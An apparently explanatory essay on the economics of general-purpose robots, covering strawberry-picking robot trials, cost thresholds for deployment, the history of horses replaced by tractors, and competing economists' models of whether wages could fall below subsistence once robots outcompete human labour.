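The Beijing strawberry robot also runs general software on a specialised body. Its soft silicone gripper is made for fruit, so only the control software could easily move to another job. With the best of the three models tested, it succeeded in 74 percent of 50 trials, took 32.6 seconds a pick and damaged 4.1 percent of the fruit.

Reaching 74 percent after less than four hours of demonstrations is impressive. Washington State University's *Researchers design robot that can pick hidden strawberries* describes a purpose-built machine that also reached 74 percent, measured as the share of ripe fruit picked, and took 20 seconds a berry. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but learned control seems to have come close to specialised engineering with far less crop-specific work.

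The arm is still much too slow to make money. Delbridge's strawberry model implies that a tray holds about 120 berries, so an arm that picks one every 32.6 seconds fills slightly less than one tray an hour, while a person fills three to eight. Hand picking costs $4.80 a tray, so the arm does about $4.40 worth of work an hour. A supervisor earning a Californian picker's wage would have to look after six arms just to cover that wage.

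The robot is slow partly because it learned from slow demonstrations. The operator, who steered it by remote control, took 40 seconds a pick on average, and the model was already faster than that. More demonstrations of the same kind would probably make it more reliable without bringing it near a human picker's speed. To get close to that speed, developers would need faster ways to steer the robot, or training that rewards speed.

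Cheap hardware could lower the cost of experiments. *Pedicel-Targeted Strawberry Harvesting via Imitation Learning on a Low-Cost Teleoperated Robotic Arm* (2026) describes a small arm that learned from 130 demonstrations to grip a strawberry by its stem and twist it off. Holding the stem avoids bruising the fruit, but the stem is only 1.3 to 3 millimetres thick and the gripper has to find it among the leaves.

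### Signs that the threshold is near

The speed a robot needs, as a share of a person's, is

s = (C / H + w / n) / w

where C is the robot's annual cost, H is the hours it works in a year, w is the hourly cost of a worker or supervisor, and n is the number of robots that one supervisor looks after. The table assumes that w is $26 and n is 10, and that robots and people make equally costly mistakes.

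| Annual cost of the robot | 900 hours | 2,000 hours | 6,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $107,000, Digit's rental price with set-up | 467% | 216% | 79% |
| $40,000 | 181% | 87% | 36% |

The lower cost is plausible if production grows. Sankar's figures imply that at 10,000 robots a year, each would cost Agility about $24,000 a year to build, install and maintain. A warehouse that runs day and night could then make money from a robot that works at little more than a third of human speed. A grower who used the same robot only for the harvest would need it to work almost twice as fast as a person.

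A robot's output over a full shift, measured by the customer and counting time lost to charging, repairs and human help, would be much better evidence than a demonstration or a success rate. The amount of supervision it needs matters almost as much. If each assist takes 30 seconds, one person can look after ten robots only if each needs help at most once every five minutes, and 100 robots only if each needs help at most once every 50 minutes.

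Shipments are weaker evidence, because so many humanoids go to laboratories and exhibitions. Even large orders from employers can be misleading. Agility has an order worth more than $300 million from an undisclosed customer that will rent 1,000 robots for three years. But as the robots go into service, the customer also receives warrants (rights to buy Agility's shares), so it is paying less than the listed price. The order also depends on Agility meeting certain milestones. In China, a government programme aims to create the capacity to deploy 10,000 robots by the end of 2026. BYD will be buying robots from itself.

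A renewal at full price would be more convincing, because the customer would know by then what the robots cost to run. If Agility delivers the 1,000 robots in 2027, the contract will come up for renewal around 2030. For farms, the equivalent would be a contractor who charges growers to pick with a robot in summer, finds paid work for the robot through the winter, and orders more robots without a subsidy.

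## Whether people can earn a living when robots do everything more cheaply

General-purpose robots are still slower than people at most jobs, and few of them save an employer money. Even if robots did every physical task more cheaply than people, including building and repairing other robots, employers might still pay for human labour, because each hour a person works frees a robot to do something else. Economists disagree about whether the pay would cover food and rent.

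### One worker, one robot and two jobs

Suppose a strawberry farm has one worker and one robot, which can do the following in an hour:

| | Picking only | Packing only |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 10 trays | 40 boxes |
| Worker | 5 trays | 10 boxes |

The robot is better at both jobs. But it gives up four boxes for every tray it picks, while the worker gives up only two, so the worker has a comparative advantage in picking.

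If the farm needs ten trays an hour, the robot could pick them all while the worker packs ten boxes. The farm does better if the worker picks five of the trays. The robot then picks the remaining five in half an hour and packs 20 boxes in the other half.

This assumes that the farm cannot get a second robot. If it can rent one for $1 an hour, half an hour's rental picks the worker's five trays for 50 cents, so the farm would pay the worker no more than 50 cents an hour. A worker as fast as the robot would be worth $1. In general, the most an employer will pay for an hour of human work is

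w = r × h

where r is the price of an hour of robot time and h is how many hours a robot would take to do the same work. The worker earns most by picking, because h is 0.5 for picking and only 0.25 for packing. Comparative advantage determines which job the worker should do, but the price of robot time limits the pay. A legal minimum wage above the ceiling would not help this worker, because the farm would rent the robot and hire no one.

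### What a low wage can buy

The ceiling on wages is high while robots are scarce. If customers pay $1 for each packed box, a robot can earn $40 an hour by packing, and farms would bid its rental price up towards that. A worker who frees half an hour of robot time each hour is then worth up to $20 an hour. As factories build more robots, competition pushes the rental price down towards the cost of providing one, which Todd thinks could eventually be 80 cents an hour or less.

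The fall in pay is less harmful because prices fall too. A robot that costs $1 an hour packs a box for 2.5 cents, so a wage of 50 cents pays for packing 20 boxes, as $20 did before. If robots made everything the worker buys, and nothing else limited production, the worker could buy as much as before.

But robots cannot make more land. Suppose a person earns $15 an hour, or $30,000 a year, and a very basic life costs $15,000 a year. Of that, $9,000 goes on goods and services that robots can provide, and $6,000 on the land under the person's home and the farmland that grows their food. Suppose robots then cut both the wage and the price of those goods and services to a thirtieth. The person now earns $1,000 a year and spends $300 of it on goods and services, which leaves $700 for land that still costs $6,000. They could live on the wage only if the cost of land fell by about 88 percent.

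Land might instead become more expensive. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with one good that machines make ever more cheaply and another in fixed supply. If people spend less in total on the automated good as its price falls, they use the savings to bid up the price of the fixed one. If they buy so much more of the automated good that their total spending on it rises, the owners of the fixed one earn less. Cheaper robot-made goods could therefore either raise or lower rents.

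### Barnett's forecast

Matthew Barnett expects scarce resources to push wages down in the long run. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he uses AGI to mean technology that can replace people in all work, including physical work. He put the chance that wages fall below what people need to survive at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100.

His argument uses a standard model of the economy,

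Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents are positive and add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If robots can replace people perfectly, every robot counts as an addition to L.

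Suppose a is 0.6. If robots multiply the labour force by 100 and nothing else grows, wages fall by 84 percent, because a hundred times as many workers share the same factories and roads. Barnett thinks this could happen quickly, since the supply of computing power has often doubled within a few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking.

If capital also grows 100-fold, only the shortage of land still lowers wages. How far they fall depends on c, the share of income that goes to landowners. The table shows the effect for illustrative values of c, assuming technology does not improve.

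| Land's share of income | Fall in wages if labour and capital grow 100-fold | Growth needed to cut wages to a sixth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 60 million-fold |
| 20% | 60% | 7,800-fold |
| 30% | 75% | 390-fold |

If land's share is 10 percent, better technology would cancel the effect of 100-fold growth by raising productivity about 58 percent. But the model may understate the danger because it holds land's share constant. If robots' owners found it hard to manage with less land, that share would rise as land ran short.

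Barnett accepts that technology could keep wages rising for many years, but argues that it cannot improve for ever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This argument is convincing about the very distant future, but it gives little reason to expect the limits to matter within a century.

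His 1-in-3 estimate for the next 20 years must therefore depend mainly on factories and infrastructure growing slowly. This argument is weaker for physical work than for office work. An AI system can copy itself in minutes, but a robot needs gears, motors and a factory. The same shortage of physical capital that would lower wages would therefore also limit the number of robots competing for manual jobs.

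Without robots, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because the workforce shrinks until employers have to pay more. Robots remove that limit because they can keep working for less than a person needs to survive. Barnett expects robots to use less energy than people for the same output.

The robot in Todd's estimate uses 0.3 kilowatts, while a human body uses about 0.1 kilowatts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. Someone who works at half the robot's speed for eight hours saves four hours of robot time, or 1.2 kilowatt-hours. If energy were the only scarce resource, a day's pay would buy half the energy the worker's body uses in a day, without counting the energy needed to grow and cook food.

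### What happened to working horses

Tabarrok (2025) is more hopeful. In *What About The Horses?*, he answers critics of an earlier post in which he argued that AGI would not make human labour worthless. In the earlier post, he pointed out that workers have received 50 to 60 percent of national income for at least 200 years, even though machines took over almost everything people did in 1800. He also compared AGI to population growth. Low-skilled workers now compete with far more people who are better than them at every task, but they still earn more than their ancestors did because highly skilled people have more valuable things to do.

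Both comparisons leave out how easy it is to make more robots. A surgeon takes about 30 years to raise and train, so surgeons stay scarce even when their pay is high. Factories can build another robot whenever it would cost less than a person. The machines of the past 200 years also needed people to run them, so employers with more machines wanted more workers.

Critics asked Tabarrok why comparative advantage had not saved the horse. Economists usually argue that machines make goods cheaper, so customers have money left to spend on other things, which creates work for the people the machines replaced. An article from the World Economic Forum (2015) objects that this argument would have applied just as well to horses.

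For a long time, demand for horses held up even as transport became more efficient. The essay *learning more from horse employment history* describes how canals let one horse pull about 50 times as much as it could on a road, but people also shipped far more goods. Railways cut the number of coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

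The number of working horses in England fell after the internal combustion engine arrived. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who reports that there were 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. Clark adds that there was always a wage at which all of them could have stayed in work, but that wage would not have paid for their feed.

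Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, found that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and had fallen below 3 million by 1960. Early tractors could plough but could not work between rows of growing crops. A general-purpose model that could do both came out in 1924, and by 1940 such models made up 85 percent of tractor sales.

Farmers reduced their horse numbers mostly by not replacing animals, rather than by getting rid of them, much as employers can shrink a workforce by hiring fewer people instead of laying workers off. The inflation-adjusted price of a mature horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925, so raising foals was no longer profitable. By 1931 breeders were producing only half the foals needed to maintain the number of horses on farms, and the average working animal was getting older.

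Falling horse prices also hid how far ahead the tractor was. Economists who compared the two often found little difference in cost, because horses had become cheap enough to compete. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this similarity in cost was only a stage in the horse's replacement. In 1940, 53 percent of farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, although tractors already supplied 65 percent of the country's farm pulling power. If fruit pickers one day cost about the same per tray as robots, we will likewise need to know whether robots have only just caught up or pickers have accepted lower pay to keep their jobs.

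Scarce land does not explain why tractors replaced farm horses. A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and tractors freed that land. According to *learning more from horse employment history*, the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. But horses also needed shelter, vets and a great deal of the farmer's time, which did not become cheaper in the same way. By 1944 tractors were saving American farmers 760 million hours a year in animal care alone. The equivalent danger for people is that rent, or anything else robots cannot make cheaper, takes up their whole wage.

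### How people differ from horses

Tabarrok gives several reasons why people should do better than horses did. Engines were about equally superior to horses at everything, he argues, whereas AI might be a thousand times better than people at programming and only twice as good at another job, in which people could then specialise. People can also use new technology, as a farmer uses a tractor. And people own the machines, so they can spend the profits on goods and services that other people provide.

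The first reason gives manual workers little reassurance. Tabarrok says he would worry if AI stopped getting much more intelligent while robotics advanced rapidly, because fairly expensive robots would then replace many workers without making society much richer. If robots can do every physical task more cheaply, manual workers lose much of the protection he relies on. Whether people get richer as a result depends on how cheap the robots are and on what AI does elsewhere.

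Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell in June 2026 about what would stay scarce after AGI, and one candidate was work that customers value because a person does it. Chess players, for example, still earn money although computers play much better. The history of horses also offers some support. By 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and similar animals, almost all kept for pleasure, because people had become rich enough to do so. But that was about a fifth as many as farms had in 1918, and few shoppers would pay extra for an apple because a person picked it.

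### Restrepo's model

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what wages would be if machines could do all work. Restrepo co-wrote the best-known study of American factory robots and sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic. He assumes that some finite amount of computing can reproduce every kind of human work, and that the amount of computing available keeps growing without limit. For physical work, "computing" includes the energy and machines that carry out the task.

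The model divides work into two kinds. Essential work, which Restrepo calls bottleneck work, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, and delivering goods. Supplementary work, which he suggests includes hospitality, crafts and live performance, can stay fixed while the economy grows, without its price soaring. By this division, most of the work in orchards and warehouses is essential.

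Machines eventually do some of every kind of essential work, even where people have a comparative advantage. If only people did an essential task such as picking fruit, the amount of picking would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the price of picking would rise until it was worth using machines. People might still pick fruit alongside the robots, but the cost of using robots would set the price.

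If all work is essential and all workers have the same skills, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + c × H)

where Q is the amount of computing, H is the number of workers, c is the computing that would reproduce one worker's labour, and A is the output from each unit of computing. One worker adds exactly as much as c units of computing would, so the wage is A × c. This is the wage ceiling from the strawberry farm, applied to the whole economy. People in supplementary work that machines have not taken over earn less than the cost of the computing that could replace them, since otherwise employers would automate that work too.

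The next table shows an illustrative economy with 100 workers. Replacing each worker takes 10 units of computing, and each unit produces $2 worth of goods an hour at constant prices.

| Units of computing | Output an hour | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4,000 | $20 | 50% |
| 9,000 | $20,000 | $20 | 10% |
| 999,000 | $2,000,000 | $20 | 0.1% |

The wage stays the same, but labour's share of income falls towards zero because nearly all the growth goes to the owners of computing. Restrepo also considers AI that does scientific research. In that case, better technology multiplies everything in the formula for output, including labour's contribution, which implies that wages keep rising, though more slowly than output.

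Restrepo concludes that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before. He imagines workers who move to a "no-AGI zone" and produce things as they used to. If their output there were worth more than their wages outside, someone would profit by setting up the zone and hiring them. Competition should therefore push average wages at least up to the old level. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) also finds that, under partial automation, a fall in labour's share can raise average wages in a competitive economy, although workers in some sectors may lose.

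An average can also hide large losses. If slow progress in AI methods holds back automation, some workers take a sudden pay cut when machines learn the last task that only those workers could do. If a shortage of computing power holds it back, wages change gradually. A shortage of robots would probably also make manual pay change gradually, because the robots built each year could replace only a limited number of people.

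### Objections to the no-AGI zone

Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if production depends on other scarce resources, such as land, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He expects AGI to expand the supply of energy and usable land, which would limit the damage. He also says the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but this does not help a worker who owns no land.

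Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers much less certain in their published reply, *Discussion*. They point out that rare earth minerals could limit growth however capable AI becomes. For Restrepo's results to hold, AI would have to find substitutes for materials, space and energy as well as for labour. They also warn that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their labour is worth.

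Thompson and colleagues also object that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation at all, whereas today's workers already depend on a great deal of machinery. They doubt that going from partial to full automation would raise pay too, because wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, by Trammell, models investors who can buy either robots or equipment that makes workers more productive, and who choose whichever earns more. Suppose each worker now has equipment worth $100,000, and a third of income goes to the owners of equipment. If a robot that replaces one worker costs $200,000, the model implies that wages stay the same. If it costs $25,000, the model implies that investors buy robots until each worker has only $12,500 worth of equipment, and wages halve. Workers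 who owned their equipment could take it with them to a no-AGI zone, but most fruit pickers and warehouse staff do not own any.

Thompson and colleagues also question whether computing will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than computer vision for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. Such delays would protect workers for a while by keeping machine time expensive, but they do not affect what happens once robots are cheaper at everything.

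In his podcast episode with Fradkin, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Seth Benzell objects that a powerful AI economy might use up the resources people need before they could start work in the zone. Even so, he sees about a 70 percent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI. That is hard to reconcile with Barnett's estimate of a 2-in-3 chance that wages will be below subsistence by 2125, and neither figure comes from a calculation.

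### The assumption that divides them

Trammell sorts the possible outcomes by whether robots replace people perfectly or imperfectly, and by what happens to output when labour and capital both double.

| If labour and capital double | Robots are imperfect replacements | Robots are perfect replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Output less than doubles | Unclear | Wages fall |
| Output doubles | Wages rise | Unclear |
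| Output more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Barnett and Restrepo both assume that machines can replace people in all work. They disagree about whether anything people need for work or survival stays scarce as machines multiply. Barnett thinks land and energy will stay scarce, so output will grow more slowly than the number of robots and each worker will produce less. Restrepo's main result does not include such resources. Tabarrok, unlike both, expects machines to remain imperfect replacements for people. Barnett commented that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own, and that he found them fairly plausible.

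Trammell thinks scarce resources have only a weak effect at present, because the owners of natural resources receive a small share of income. He argues that a worker need not become poor once a robot can do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, though many people assume otherwise. If nothing else is scarce, that kilowatt-hour can produce a lot of valuable goods, so its price is high, and labour that saves it is worth just as much.

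But even if land is not scarce and robots are imperfect, wages could fall if investors stop buying tools for people. Trammell gives an example in which some production uses only machines and the rest combines machines with workers. If equipment owners receive a third of the income in the part that uses workers, a fourfold improvement in the machine-only technology halves wages, unless the technology that helps workers improves too. To keep wages steady, the workers' technology would have to improve about half as fast, or about 5 percent a year if the machine-only technology improved by 10 percent. *Learning more from horse employment history* considers a similar case in which the workers' technology improves by only 1 to 2 percent a year, and human labour eventually becomes obsolete.

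*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income can stay above zero even as machines take over the last human tasks, if better technology or more capital raises the value of the remaining work fast enough. But that income can still be too little to live on. Tabarrok's critics made the same point about comparative advantage, and he accepts that high wages are not guaranteed. So Barnett's forecast could be right even if human labour is always worth something.

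People whose wages fell below subsistence would not necessarily be poor. Barnett expects that they could live comfortably on investments, government payments or charity, and Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource and sharing the returns. Trammell thinks full automation might even increase redistribution, because high taxes can discourage people from working but would not reduce the work robots do. A fruit picker with no savings would depend almost entirely on whether governments redistributed income.
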